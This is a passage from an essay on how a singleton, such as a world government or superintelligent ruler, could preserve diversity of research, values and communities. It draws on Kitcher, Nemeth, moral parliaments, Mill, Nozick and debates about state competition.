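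Kitcher distinguishes believing a theory from pursuing it, and a singleton could tell its researchers to pursue a theory it did not believe. Human scientists may need another motive. In Kitcher's model, people who care only about winning a prize spread out across methods, because those who choose a less promising method would share the prize with fewer people. With the same figures, 72 would choose X-rays and 28 guesswork, giving an 81 per cent chance of success. But if a method needs many people before it makes progress, nobody gains by switching to it alone. Kitcher suggests that laboratory directors could solve this by taking their students with them. The philosopher Michael Strevens argued that giving all the credit to the first discoverer also helps to divide scientists sensibly among methods.

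These results depend on strong assumptions about what scientists know. *Robustness and idealization in models of cognitive labor* (2010) relaxed the assumptions in computer simulations and found that the outcome could change greatly, sometimes reversing the original models' predictions. The assumption that scientists know how many people are working on each method would be less of a problem for a singleton, which could easily find out.

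Stubbornness can also keep people working on a weaker theory. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move continents, but Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists went on developing Alfred Wegener's theory that they drift. Kitcher thinks science was better off for it, even if du Toit was being unreasonable. He thinks the same of Joseph Priestley, who defended the mistaken phlogiston theory of burning long after most chemists had given it up.

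The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied a related danger, that researchers learn from one another too quickly. After a large study in 1954 failed to find bacteria in people's stomachs, most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and turned out to be right. In Zollman's simulations, communities whose members heard from only a few colleagues took longer to agree than those where everyone heard from everyone, but they settled on the better option more often. Strong initial opinions had a similar effect, but combining them with limited communication was harmful because the community took too long to agree. *Diversity and the division of cognitive labor*, a review that covers Kitcher, Strevens and Zollman, finds that many of the benefits come from differences among researchers.

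Sharing results can lead every hospital to drop a good treatment. If the new treatment works 80 per cent of the time and ten hospitals all rely on one trial, there is a 20 per cent chance that all ten drop it. If each hospital runs its own trial before hearing about the others, the chance that all ten trials fail is about one in ten million. A singleton would naturally collect every result and act on it at once. To copy Zollman's slower communities, it would have to pay for trials of treatments that looked worse in its own records.

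### Critics who mean it

A singleton might instead try to preserve its doubts by appointing someone to argue for the ideas it rejects. Experiments by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth suggest this works badly, at least with people.

Nemeth describes the experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, groups of four discussed how much money an injured person should receive. They sat behind partitions and communicated by computer, which let the experimenters script every message that participants saw. All the participants initially wanted to award less than $150,000. Some then met no disagreement. Others read identical arguments for a much larger sum, either from someone who seemed to believe them or from someone the experimenter had asked to play devil's advocate.

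Participants who faced a sincere dissenter had more thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons they had been right.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then tested whether a better devil's advocate would help. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds with an accomplice of the experimenters, who typed the same scripted comments whether she was presented as a sincere dissenter or a devil's advocate. Some groups did not know what the advocate really thought, some knew she disagreed with her assigned position, and some knew she agreed with it. Knowing her view made no difference. Only the sincere dissenter led people to suggest more solutions and more creative ones, even though the advocate who believed her position had made the same arguments.

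Part of Nemeth's explanation is that nobody can change the mind of someone playing a part, so listeners treat the exchange differently. That would be a weakness of human listeners, and a superintelligence might judge an argument on its merits whoever made it. AI debaters assigned a side did help judges in the experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues described earlier, perhaps because the researchers rewarded each debater for winning. A critic without such a reward may not try very hard. Business Standard's *Book Extract* points out that a devil's advocate has little to gain by pressing an attack on the prevailing view.

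Sincere critics may not change the decision either. The Catholic Church created the office of devil's advocate in 1587 to argue against proposed saints, and ended its traditional form in 1983. It later invited a real opponent, the writer Christopher Hitchens, to argue against Mother Teresa, heard him, and decided his argument was irrelevant. A singleton could listen to its critics just as carefully and still fund nothing they wanted.

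### A parliament of moral theories

More evidence could show how many people would use a smell recorder, but it might never show how much animals matter compared with people. Trying out different ways of life, which John Stuart Mill called experiments of living, might resolve some disagreements about values, but even a superintelligence could remain uncertain about others.

Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, suggests handling doubts about which moral theory is true with an imaginary parliament. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to the probability that it is true, and the delegates bargain and vote. Suppose somebody assigns 90 per cent probability to egoism, the view that they should look after only themselves, and 10 per cent to utilitarianism, which counts everyone's happiness equally. The parliament might let them live mostly selfishly but have them give part of their income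 to preventing human extinction, because the utilitarian delegates would concede nearly everything else to get this.

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) applies the idea to Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She gives 40 per cent probability to a theory on which only human welfare matters, which favours the pie because she would enjoy it most. She gives 30 per cent to a theory that counts pigs but not clams, 10 per cent to one that counts all animals, and 20 per cent to a ban on eating pork. She would order the pie if she followed the theory she finds most probable, and the linguine if she chose the dish most likely to be permissible. Her parliament would probably choose the curry, because none of the delegates strongly objects to it, though few like it best.

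To stop a majority from getting its way on everything, the delegates bargain as if a lottery would decide, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. The option with the most votes actually wins, but the delegates never find out. Newberry and Ord admit that a real parliament would realize this. If a singleton's delegates were people or independent AI agents, the singleton would have to hold real lotteries and sometimes let an option with fewer votes win.

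Whoever sets up the parliament can also influence the result by deciding what counts as a separate theory. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) gives an example with a related voting system, in which a theory's vote is the square root of its budget. The choice is whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. Utilitarianism, with a budget of 0.6, casts 0.77 votes for diverting it. Deontology, which forbids the killing, has a budget of 0.4 and casts 0.63 votes against. But if the designer treats deontology as two variants with budgets of 0.2 each, together they cast 0.89 votes and win. Newberry and Ord's parliament avoids this particular problem because delegates vote individually, and splitting a theory does not give it more delegates.

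*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) discusses using an automated parliament to steer powerful AI, but warns that this would not guarantee a good outcome for people. A minority view would get concessions there without having to persuade the majority. But it would have delegates in proportion to the probability the singleton gives it, so a view that falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent would lose nine-tenths of them. Newberry and Ord leave open when a later parliament may repeal an earlier decision, so a community that relied on last year's bargain could lose its funding this year.

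### Separate budgets

Some philanthropists already divide money between values they cannot reconcile. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funds work on global health, animal welfare, catastrophic risks and scientific progress. It uses "worldview" to mean a set of debatable moral and factual beliefs that favours one kind of giving.

Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky gave one argument for this from diminishing returns. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), he guesses that ten times as much money for a cause like farm animal welfare would do only about twice as much good. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and one unit of money does 5 units of good under the best of them and 1 under each of the others. Splitting ten units of money equally does 14 units of good, while giving it all to the best worldview does only 10, twice what one unit does. The equal split does more good as long as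 the best worldview is less than nine times as good as each of the others. Within that limit, a funder could, like Kitcher's monarch, be sure which option was best and still support the rest.

This calculation needs a common measure of good, and Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* doubts that one is available. Coefficient Giving therefore tends to allocate money by how credible each worldview seems, though it says it might choose differently if it came to believe that one worldview overwhelmingly dominated. The funder's attitude to risk also matters. In a model in *Statistical foundations for worldview diversification*, a funder that maximises the expected good puts everything into one cause, while a funder that guards against the worst case splits its money equally.

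Separate budgets can protect a worldview from having to justify each grant to its rivals. Open Philanthropy once planned to divide its capital into "buckets", each with its own standards for judging grants. But *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (2023) argues that rigid budgets can prevent changes that would benefit every worldview. For example, an animal welfare fund might have an unusually good project this year and a health fund might have one next year, so both would gain if they could lend to each other. Open Philanthropy considered treating worldviews as agents that make such deals. However, the donors kept the final decision about how much each bucket received, so they could cut any bucket's funding if they changed their minds.

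Karnofsky's other argument applies even when the decision-maker has no doubt about which cause is best. Suppose ten people with incompatible values agree on a rule before learning which of them will control all the money. If the winner spends everything on their own cause, each person has a one in ten chance of getting 2 units of what they value, or 0.2 on average. If the winner has to split the money equally, each gets 1 unit for certain. They would all choose the split, although the eventual winner gets half of what they could have had.

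A singleton is much like the winner in this story. If it accepted the argument, it would fund values it was certain were wrong, out of fairness to the people who held them. But nobody made this agreement, and the singleton already knows it won. Its support would last only as long as it cared about this kind of fairness.

### Giving the money away

The singleton could also give money permanently to people who disagree with it, so that its later opinions could not end their funding. This matters most for ideas that take decades to gain acceptance. Wegener proposed continental drift in 1912, and most geologists accepted it only in the 1960s. If a funder renews a grant every year, with a 5 per cent chance each time that it becomes confident enough to stop, the grant has only about an 8 per cent chance of lasting fifty years.

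Such gifts can be sincere even if the singleton thinks poorly of every project they pay for. Suppose it gives 1 unit each to 1,000 people whose projects it has rejected. It was right about 995 of the projects, which return nothing, and wrong about the other 5, which return 300 units each. The gifts cost 1,000 units and bring in 1,500, although the singleton could not have identified the five in advance. Its reason to pay would come from its record of rejecting good ideas, since it would see no reason to fund any one project on its merits.

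To know that record, it has to fund some of the ideas it rejects and see what happens. It could choose them by lottery, so that its opinion did not decide which ones got a chance. If thousands failed and none succeeded, it would have a fair reason to spend less on them. That is a much better test than how confident it feels about a particular idea, though it can count only the successes it can recognise.

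The singleton should not pay people specifically for disagreeing, because some would invent disagreements to get the money. It would do better to give everyone an equal share to invest, or to choose recipients at random. Even then, the singleton could undo much of the benefit by persuading the recipients that it was right, which a superintelligence might do easily and without meaning any harm.

A permanent gift is a binding commitment, and a singleton may struggle to make one because nobody above it can enforce it. The same is true of a promise never to rescue failing projects. But breaking the promise behind a gift requires the singleton to take somebody's money, which everyone can see, whereas nobody can be sure why a funder declines to renew a grant. The singleton would still need to stop recipients from building dangerous weapons, so it could break its promise less openly by calling a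 project dangerous when it only thought it foolish.

Permanent support also protects people who are wrong, who could live off the interest on an endowment for centuries. The singleton could avoid this by giving a group a fixed sum, enough for thirty years, promising not to interfere, and refusing to add anything afterwards. The group could then ignore the singleton's opinion during that time, but would have to persuade someone else to fund it before the money ran out.

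## Protected communities and experiments in living

A group with thirty years of funding and a promise of non-interference could go beyond a research project and found a town with its own laws, schools and ideas about how to live. Mill made the classic case for allowing this in *On Liberty* (1859), and gave two reasons.

One is that such experiments produce evidence. People are fallible, so Mill wanted the worth of different ways of life "proved practically". He expected few experiments to improve on existing customs, but thought that without them human life would become "a stagnant pool". He credited Europe's progress to its variety. Its nations and classes took different paths, and although each would gladly have forced the others onto its own, none succeeded for long. A singleton could succeed. (Mill contrasted Europe with a China that he believed had stood still for thousands of years,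 which is poor history.)

Mill's other reason is that choosing one's own life is valuable in itself. He accepted that someone could follow a good path without using their own judgement, but he asked what such a person would be worth as a human being. He thought a sensible person's way of arranging their life is best "because it is his own mode", even if another would be better in itself.

Under a singleton, two reasons for allowing experiments in living could conflict: they produce evidence about how to live, and they let people decide for themselves. Suppose a superintelligence can reliably predict that a woman would be happiest keeping bees. Her trying other trades would produce little new evidence, but it would still matter that she decided for herself. If only evidence mattered, the singleton should assign people to communities at random, as doctors assign patients in a trial. People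 who choose a silent monastery probably like silence more than most, so their happiness there is weak evidence about how monastery life would suit anyone else.

Mill also thought the state should collect the results of many trials and pass them on, "instead of tolerating no experiments but its own". A singleton could collect and share these results extremely well.

### Nozick's framework for utopia

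In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) turns experiments in living into a design for a whole society. He asks readers to imagine a world and fill it with people. Those people can stay or leave for worlds they imagine themselves, and the inhabitants of those worlds can do the same. A world is stable if nobody in it can imagine another lasting world where they would rather live.

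No world with a tyrant could be stable, because the subjects would leave for an identical one without the tyrant. Competition would also protect ordinary members. Suppose a community produces 80 without a baker and 100 with her. If it offers her only 5 of the extra 20, another community that would gain as much from her can offer 10, and the bidding continues until she gets about 20.

Nozick forbids the creator of an imagined world to fill it with slaves who want nothing more than to be slaves, or to give people a history that the creator knows will produce such a wish. A singleton could cheat in the same way in real life. It might understand upbringing well enough to raise people who never wanted to leave, and its communities would then look stable.

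Nozick's practical version, which he calls the framework, is a society of many communities that people can found, join, reshape and leave. His main argument for it is that people differ. He lists Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Buddha, Frank Sinatra and several dozen others, and asks whether one kind of life would be best for them all. He also doubts that anybody could design the best society just by thinking, even if one kind were best for everyone. He would rather let communities try different designs, people leave the ones they dislike, and others copy the ones that flourish. Unlike the residents of Tiebout's towns, these people can invent new kinds of community. Nozick insists that their ideas be tried out, "and not merely simulated on a computer".

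A central authority would stop communities from invading one another, settle their disputes and enforce each person's right to leave. Controlling this authority is the hardest part when it is a singleton, but Nozick set that problem aside because he had nothing to add to the usual literature on checks and balances.

Bader points out in *The framework for utopia* that people may stay in a community they consider second-rate if leaving has a cost or someone coerces them, so a community's stability doesn't by itself show that its members think it is the best. Bader also argues that many states with more functions than Nozick's minimal state would allow experiments in living. This helps the case for a singleton that does more than keep the peace, for example by paying people's moving costs.

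### Two archipelagos

In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), the political theorist Chandran Kukathas describes a free society as a sea of islands, each with its own authority. People can associate according to conscience and can leave, but the central authority does not try to make the islands liberal. Kukathas accepted that some communities would treat their members badly, but he was more afraid of a state with the power to reform them all.

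Alexander's blog post *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014) gives the central government more duties. In its thought experiment, a wizard reveals an unknown archipelago and offers a free ship to any group large enough to start a colony. Conservative Christians found one colony, social justice activists another, and dieters a third where nobody may leave open boxes of doughnuts out. Alexander wants to separate these groups because many harms, such as those from tobacco advertising, come from shared surroundings, and people never stop arguing about which ones justify a ban.

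The islands' common government, UniGov, prevents wars and stops communities from polluting one another. It also protects each community from unwanted broadcasts, guarantees that anyone can leave, and sets rules for bringing up children.

### Rules for a singleton's archipelago

A right to leave does little for someone no other community will accept. UniGov therefore pays for the journey and runs a capital city that admits anyone. Nozick raises harder cases, such as someone who trained at the community's expense after promising to work there, someone who would abandon a family, and someone who is escaping punishment. The singleton could let people leave immediately and collect any debts from their later income. It could send back fugitives only for acts that are also crimes elsewhere, so that a community couldn't keep people from leaving by making it a crime to plan to leave.

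The singleton would also have to decide whether people can sign away their right to leave. Nozick thought a free system would let people sell themselves into slavery. Mill had earlier rejected this, because the reason for respecting people's choices is their freedom, and this choice would end it. A singleton would do better to follow Mill, because if members cannot leave, their staying doesn't show that the community suits them.

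Children have not consented to the communities they grow up in. Mill wanted the state to require an education for every child but leave most of the teaching to others. Children would take a public examination each year, and questions on disputed subjects would cover only facts, such as who holds an opinion and why. In Alexander's archipelago, a UniGov teacher tells every child about the other communities and how to reach them. Nozick also thought children must somehow learn about the alternatives, but he noted that some parents would not want theirs to hear of a place with great sexual freedom a hundred miles away.

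Courts have faced a similar conflict. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court let Amish parents, who belong to a strict Christian group, take their children out of school at about 14. Justice William Douglas objected that the court had not found out what most of the children wanted. A singleton might err in the other direction by using a superintelligent teacher. If the teacher described the outside world as engagingly as it could, it might empty a strict community within a generation without telling the children anything false. Former members and people from other communities would be safer teachers.

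Adults also need information, but some communities exist partly to keep the outside world out. The singleton could forbid anyone to broadcast television into a village that rejects it, and require the village to let its members visit a public library outside.

People who leave need money too. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), the Supreme Court of Canada decided that men expelled from a Hutterite colony, a Christian farming community that holds its property in common, had no claim to a share of it. Suppose a colony of 100 people owns a farm worth 10 million. If everyone who left took an equal share, 100,000, the colony might have to sell a tenth of its farm after ten departures. The singleton could pay them itself, but a payment of 100,000 would also be an incentive to leave. A grant that covered a year's living costs and some training might be a fair compromise.

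A ban on dangerous pathogens and similar weapons would have to cover every community, so the singleton would need to inspect them all. Inspectors looking for pathogens can also see how people pray and raise their children. The singleton could limit this intrusion by using detectors that reveal only whether a banned weapon is present.

Founding a new community takes land and people. Alexander's founders sail to uninhabited islands, but these would eventually run out. People with rare tastes may also struggle to find one another. Suppose a community needs 5,000 people to support a school and a hospital, and one person in a million would like to live there. In a world of 8 billion, only 8,000 people would want to join, and the community would need nearly two-thirds of them to move there. The singleton could help them find one another or subsidise a smaller settlement. It could also keep some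 land in reserve so people born later could found communities too.

That reserve would not last if some communities grew quickly. Mill thought that parents who had many children in an overcrowded country harmed everyone who worked for a living, and that the state could legitimately forbid couples to marry unless they could support a family. A milder rule would give each community a fixed territory, so a community that doubled its population would halve its own land per person without reducing its neighbours'. But children do not choose how many siblings they have, so the singleton would still have to guarantee each child a minimum.

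### When leaving is not a real option

The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued in 2002 that rights of exit do least for the people who most need them. In many traditional groups, girls get less schooling than boys, marry young and learn from childhood that their role is to obey. By the time a woman can legally leave, she may have several children, no qualifications and be unable to imagine living any other way. Okin added that such a woman may not want to leave at all, because she loves her family and religion and wants fairer treatment within them.

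Mill noticed part of this problem. He condemned Mormon polygamy, and thought women accepted it because custom taught them to regard marriage as the one thing they needed. He still opposed using force against the Mormons, as long as they attacked nobody and let dissatisfied members leave, and the women who suffered did not ask outsiders for help.

Kukathas replies to critics of exit rights that people can be free to leave even when they would lose a great deal by doing so. Alexander concedes that people should not have to leave home to escape oppression, but argues that if nobody has managed to end the oppression, a way out is a large improvement.

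Schooling, money and somewhere to go would meet much of Okin's objection, but they would not help a woman who wants to stay. Nozick saw that telling someone to leave a community where they have spent much of their life is a worse answer than telling an outsider not to join. He suggested that people could sign contracts entitling them to compensation if their community changed its rules, but a girl born there would not have signed one.

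The singleton could therefore guarantee a few rights inside every community, such as protection from violence and a minimum age for marriage. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, Nozick eventually took a similar view, holding in 2001 that a society may compel people to follow only an "ethics of respect", a set of rights against interference. That would include a ban on violence but probably not compulsory schooling. Every added right makes communities more alike, so the singleton would have to keep the list short.

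### Protecting communities or letting them fail

The singleton also has to decide whether communities can fail. If it permanently gives each one land and a subsidy, they will remain varied. But some may survive only because their members would lose the subsidy by leaving, and a community that has found a better way to live will have no more influence than one that has not.

If communities can grow and disappear, the ones that grow may not be the ones people prefer. The Shakers, an American Christian group that practised celibacy, had several thousand members in the mid-nineteenth century and have only a handful today. The Amish have large families, most of their children stay in the community, and their population doubles about every twenty years.

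Suppose two communities each start with a generation of 1,000 people. In the first, couples have two children, who all stay, and enough outsiders join to make each generation a fifth larger than the last. In the second, couples have six children, 15 per cent of whom leave, and no outsider wants to join. After four generations, the first has about 2,100 people and the second has about 42,000. If land and votes were allocated by population, the less attractive community would end up with nearly all of both.

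The singleton could apply Bostrom's idea of changing what evolution rewards by granting communities extra land for adults who moved in but none for births. Communities would then have to appeal to adults, which is closer to what Nozick wanted. They could still do so with misleading advertising, or with entertainment so absorbing that residents never left.

It may be better to let practices spread without requiring communities to grow. Many people own Shaker-style chairs without being Shakers. If one village finds a better way to look after old people, the singleton could publish the results, as Mill proposed, and a thousand other villages could copy it. A community could still close when too few people wanted to live there, and its land would return to the reserve. But a way of life is harder to copy than a chair, because its practices may depend on one another. For example, a town that copied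 a monastery's silence without its prayers might find the silence unbearable.

### Keeping many futures open

Will MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, complained in an interview with 80,000 Hours that nobody had a vision of a good society that humans share with trillions of AI beings. He said he had "no clue" what one would look like.

MacAskill has since proposed aiming for "viatopia", a state of society from which people could still reach a very good future, whatever that turns out to be. He suggests that a viatopia would have very little risk of extinction or another permanent catastrophe. Many moral views could flourish, many futures would remain possible, and people would make major decisions through careful reflection. An archipelago of protected communities could help keep different moral views alive, but it would not by itself produce good decisions about matters that affect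 everyone.

It might not lead to a very good future either. MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse argue that a rich, free and diverse world could still fall far short of the best one because of a single moral mistake, such as disregarding the suffering of digital minds. If so, people who were content in many different communities might see no reason to look for anything better.

Another weakness is that MacAskill has written little about viatopia given how important he considers it, so it is unclear which institutions it would need. Keeping futures open also means preventing some choices. If a community wanted to send self-copying probes to claim other galaxies, somebody would have to make it wait. Robin Hanson made a related objection in 2021 to the "long reflection", an earlier proposal that humanity should work out its values before doing anything irreversible. He argued that this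 would require a world government strong enough to suppress competition, and that such a government might never let the reflection end.

### Experiments that an overseer can end

Philosophers disagree about whether people are free if a ruler could interfere with them but does not. On one common view they are, so a community that the singleton leaves alone for a thousand years is free throughout that time. Philip Pettit and other philosophers in the republican tradition argue instead that a slave with a kind master is still not free, because the slave depends on the master's goodwill.

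Whichever view is right, the singleton's power to end an experiment makes the results less informative. People who know that the singleton can close their town may avoid anything they think it dislikes, even if it has never threatened them. The singleton might then point out that it has never closed a community, when the reason is that everybody has learned to be careful.

A useful guarantee would resemble the one suggested for internal markets, with grounds for intervention fixed in advance and applied by someone other than the overseer. The grounds might be attacking outsiders, holding people captive or making banned weapons. Judges chosen by lot from other communities could apply them, although they might dislike an unusual community as much as the overseer did. Penalties should also fall on the people responsible, not on the whole community. In Alexander's story, UniGov burns the city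 and salts the fields of any community where someone obstructs a departure, so one father who bullied his child into staying could end an experiment involving ten thousand people.

It is harder to stop the overseer from breaking the guarantee. If the communities had enough force to resist the overseer, it would not be a singleton. But the communities could form the singleton together. A world republic could require three-quarters of its communities to agree before closing one, so no single official could do it. A superintelligent machine that ruled alone would need values that made it leave in place even communities it had come to despise, and their members would need a way to check that it had those values.

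Nozick thought that people should be able to revise the details of the framework but that it should always remain voluntary. For a singleton, that would mean making the rights to leave and to found new communities permanent, while letting later generations correct the first designers' mistakes in the rules on land, schooling and weapons.

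## Whether internal competition survives without outside rivals

Rights to leave and to found new communities would last only as long as the singleton upheld them, and no outside power could punish it for stopping. The main weakness of the comparisons with firms and states is that those overseers faced outside pressure. Oticon had to outsell other makers of hearing aids, buyers acquired a third of the American conglomerates, and Beijing wanted to catch up with richer countries. Each overseer stood to lose something by running its internal contests badly, so their record cannot show how one would behave without that pressure.

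### What corrects a failing state

Bostrom lists several things that limit the damage when a state stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system. Other states may overtake it or intervene, and some of its people may emigrate. Technology from abroad may reach it anyway, and the sight of more successful societies may inspire reform or revolution. A singleton could reproduce all of these checks for its regions, but hardly any of them would apply to the singleton itself.

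| Correction | When a region fails | When the singleton fails |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals overtake it | Works if regions can gain and lose | No rivals exist |
| Outsiders intervene | The singleton can step in | Nobody is strong enough |
| People emigrate | Works if borders are open | They have nowhere to go |
| Ideas arrive from elsewhere | Works | Ideas come only from its own regions |
| Examples inspire reform | Works | Examples come only from its own regions |

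Competition through ideas and examples could partly survive without outside rivals. If the singleton made every child start school at eight when six would be better, no region could show this, because none would be free to try it. The singleton could therefore exempt a tenth of its regions, chosen by lot, from each rule that security did not require. In a world republic, voters who saw the results could demand a change. If a machine ruled alone, the results would lead to change only if it was willing to learn from them. Competition with outside rivals does not depend on that willingness, because conquest or economic defeat can remove a government that refuses to learn.

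### Hanson on cultural drift

Robin Hanson argues on Overcoming Bias that societies used to have so much competition partly because their governments were too weak to replace it. That competition kept cultures adaptive, by which he means good at surviving and reproducing. More capable governments could let societies manage with less competition, and cultures could then drift into dysfunction.

Nothing Human's *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift* explains why competition inside a group may not correct bad rules that the whole group shares. A company can let its staff write memos in different ways and copy the best, but it has one procedure for firing people. If that procedure is bad, the company may learn this only by losing to another company. In the same way, no contest inside a singleton could test a rule that the singleton imposed on everyone.

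Hanson thinks selection among cultures works when there are many of them, bad ones fail quickly, and neither the cultures nor their surroundings change too fast. By his estimate, the world of 1700 had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, most of them close to starvation, and its economy doubled about once every thousand years. Nation-building then reduced the number of cultures to one or two hundred. Elites everywhere now share much the same culture, and the economy doubles in less than twenty years. These counts are rough because they depend on which differences matter, but variety has surely declined.

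If each society independently has a 10 per cent chance of adopting some ruinous custom, the average person faces the same risk whether the world has one society or ten. But with ten, the chance that all of them adopt it is one in ten billion, so any that do will almost always have a better example to copy. With only one society, there is a one in ten chance that no better example exists.

Hanson's worst case involves futarchy, his proposed system in which people vote on goals and betting markets pick the policies most likely to achieve them. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, on Overcoming Bias, he imagines a world futarchy with the goal of lasting as long as possible while pleasing its residents. It might be very good at keeping rivals from rising while falling birth rates shrank humanity "comfortably toward extinction".

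Fast-growing groups such as the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews) might eventually replace today's shrinking majority, which Hanson suggests could take a couple of centuries. If the 400,000 Amish kept doubling every twenty years, they would number about 410 million after two centuries and 13 billion after three. A singleton that regarded such a group as a threat could stop it long before then.

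However, an adaptive culture is not necessarily good. The cultural selection of 1700 that Hanson describes worked through famine, disease and war, and Bostrom's mindless economy would also be highly adaptive. A singleton might be right to end that kind of selection if it had another way to notice its mistakes.

### Steering toward a goal

Hanson does not want to return to the world of 1700 either, and his own proposal partly supports the singleton's defenders. Overcoming Bias' *A Governance Innovation Crisis* contrasts "dumb" evolution with managed evolution, in which a culture deliberately pursues a goal that helps it stay adaptive. He favours a goal that people could treat as sacred and that a collapsing civilisation could not reach, such as a million people living in space.

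In another post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson suggests markets that estimate the future success of small groups. Governors would earn rewards when the estimate for their group rose and lose their jobs when it fell. This resembles China's promotion tournaments, but uses forecasts instead of growth figures. Hanson was still looking for such methods in October 2026, when he warned that civilisations may keep rising and falling unless people find ways to drive adaptation "besides mass death and fragmentation".

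A singleton could run these markets for its regions, but nobody could fire the singleton. It could also reach its goal and still fail in other ways. If the goal were to have a million people living in space, for example, the singleton could achieve it while stopping all research it disliked. Hanson expects competent governance to make places with good goals much more adaptive and places with bad goals much less so. He thinks this would be useful in the long run, but only if places with bad goals can lose to the others. If a singleton gave every region the same goal and that goal was bad, there would be no region with a better goal to lose to.

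### Europe's rival states

History offers a partial test, because emperors ruled China for long periods while Europe stayed divided after the fall of Rome. Joel Mokyr argues in a VoxEU column that this division helped Europe industrialise. Its rulers competed for the best thinkers and artisans, and those who suppressed new ideas risked losing their cleverest subjects. When Italian authorities banned Galileo's books, people smuggled them out, and publishers in Strasbourg and Leiden printed them.

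Mokyr thinks political division helped Europe only because it also had a common market for ideas. Scholars wrote in Latin, travelled widely and corresponded across borders, so an author in a small state could reach the whole continent. A singleton could provide such a market better than any earlier government.

The historian Walter Scheidel goes further in *Escape from Rome* (2019), which traces Europe's parliaments, independent cities and overseas exploration to its political division. Koyama's review of the book, *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions* (2021), finds this emphasis on division fairly persuasive. Scheidel calls the long voyages that China's Ming emperors sponsored in the early fifteenth century "a textbook case of monopolistic decision making". The court launched them at enormous expense and ended them when its preferences changed. In Europe, Columbus could take his plan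 to Spain after Portugal had turned it down. But Scheidel also says the Ming voyages brought no tangible material benefit, so ending them may have been sensible.

Rivalry could have helped Europe by pushing rulers to innovate or by stopping them from suppressing innovators. In a passage quoted by the Schumacher Center for a New Economics, Scheidel gives more weight to the limit on suppression. That is encouraging for a singleton, which could not reproduce the pressure on rulers but could leave innovators alone. However, it would have to restrain itself every time an idea offended it. Europe's innovators did not need such restraint, because many rulers tried to silence them and failed when other rulers would not cooperate.

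A singleton might have less reason to suppress ideas than an insecure king. In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) model elites who block new technology because it could cost them power. Suppose a railway would bring a ruler 20 in extra revenue, and staying in power is worth 100. If the railway raises the chance of a successful revolt by 30 percentage points, the ruler expects to lose 30 and blocks it. A ruler whom nobody can overthrow loses nothing and allows it. In the model, elites are accordingly unlikely to block development when they are highly entrenched, and also when political competition is strong. But an entrenched ruler with no outside rivals loses only the 20 by failing to build the railway, whereas one with ambitious neighbours might lose the country.

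### Song China and the price of division

The best counterexample to the European argument is China under the Song dynasty, from 960 to 1279. Hymes points out that printing, gunpowder, the compass and government paper money all first came into wide use there. Ko, Koyama and Sng write in *Unified China; Divided Europe* that China was also the most developed part of the world for much of history, usually as a unified empire.

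Song growth did not last. Xu argues that such bursts tend to settle into a static equilibrium that only major upheaval can break. But the Song also had dangerous neighbours, losing northern China to one of them in 1127 and eventually the rest to the Mongols. The dynasty therefore shows that one government can preside over great inventiveness at home, but not that it could do so without outside rivals.

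The Qing dynasty is a closer match for a singleton, because after 1683 it faced much less military competition for over a century. Koyama describes the historian Tonio Andrade's argument that China had often been divided and at war before then, so it differed less from Europe's warring states than many people suppose. Andrade still accepts that competition between states drove military innovation. A singleton would most want to avoid that kind of innovation, and the link is weaker evidence about innovation in medicine or music.

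Division placed a heavy burden on Europe. Koyama estimates that France had about 2 per cent of its population in the army in 1695, compared with about 0.5 per cent in Qing China. Ko, Koyama and Sng (2018) argue in *Unified China and Divided Europe* that unity gave China lower taxes and faster population growth in peacetime, but made it more vulnerable to occasional disasters. War was more common in Europe, but the most devastating premodern wars happened in China. Scheidel acknowledges on Rorotoko that Europe's division caused much suffering there and around the world. The same rivalry could do far more harm with modern weapons.

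It is hard to say how much of Europe's success came from its division, because Europe is the only case of a region industrialising first. India, the Middle East and Africa were also divided for much of their history, as Mokyr points out, and did not industrialise first. Western Europe itself remained poorer than the most advanced parts of Asia for centuries after Rome fell. According to Reason, the historian Ian Morris has argued almost the opposite of Scheidel's view about large empires. The evidence that rival states make new ideas harder to suppress seems fairly good, because the smuggled books and fleeing scholars are well documented, but the evidence that a ruler without rivals must stagnate is much weaker.

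### A ruler that does not decay

Defenders of a singleton can reply that past rulers were human. Bostrom warns against assuming that a singleton would share the faults of large human bureaucracies, such as rigidity, lack of imagination and a tendency to expand their own powers.

One of Hanson's concerns in *Will World Government Rot?*, on Overcoming Bias, is that rulers without outside competitors have more freedom to entrench themselves and to fight over wealth instead of creating it. He also observes that large software systems and legal codes become tangled and harder to change until somebody simplifies or replaces them. Industries with many firms keep improving because new firms can displace old ones. He leaves open whether world government would decay, and wonders whether a simple, modular one could avoid it. A superintelligence might be able to rewrite its laws and software from scratch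 whenever they became tangled, and it would have no heirs or courtiers to enrich.

It could also keep its aims fixed, so that a change in the court's tastes would not end a useful programme, but any mistake in those aims would persist too. Outside rivals can punish a government for an honest error as well as for laziness or corruption. Hanson's comfortable world government could be diligent, honest and completely faithful to the goal its citizens gave it, even if that goal was a mistake.

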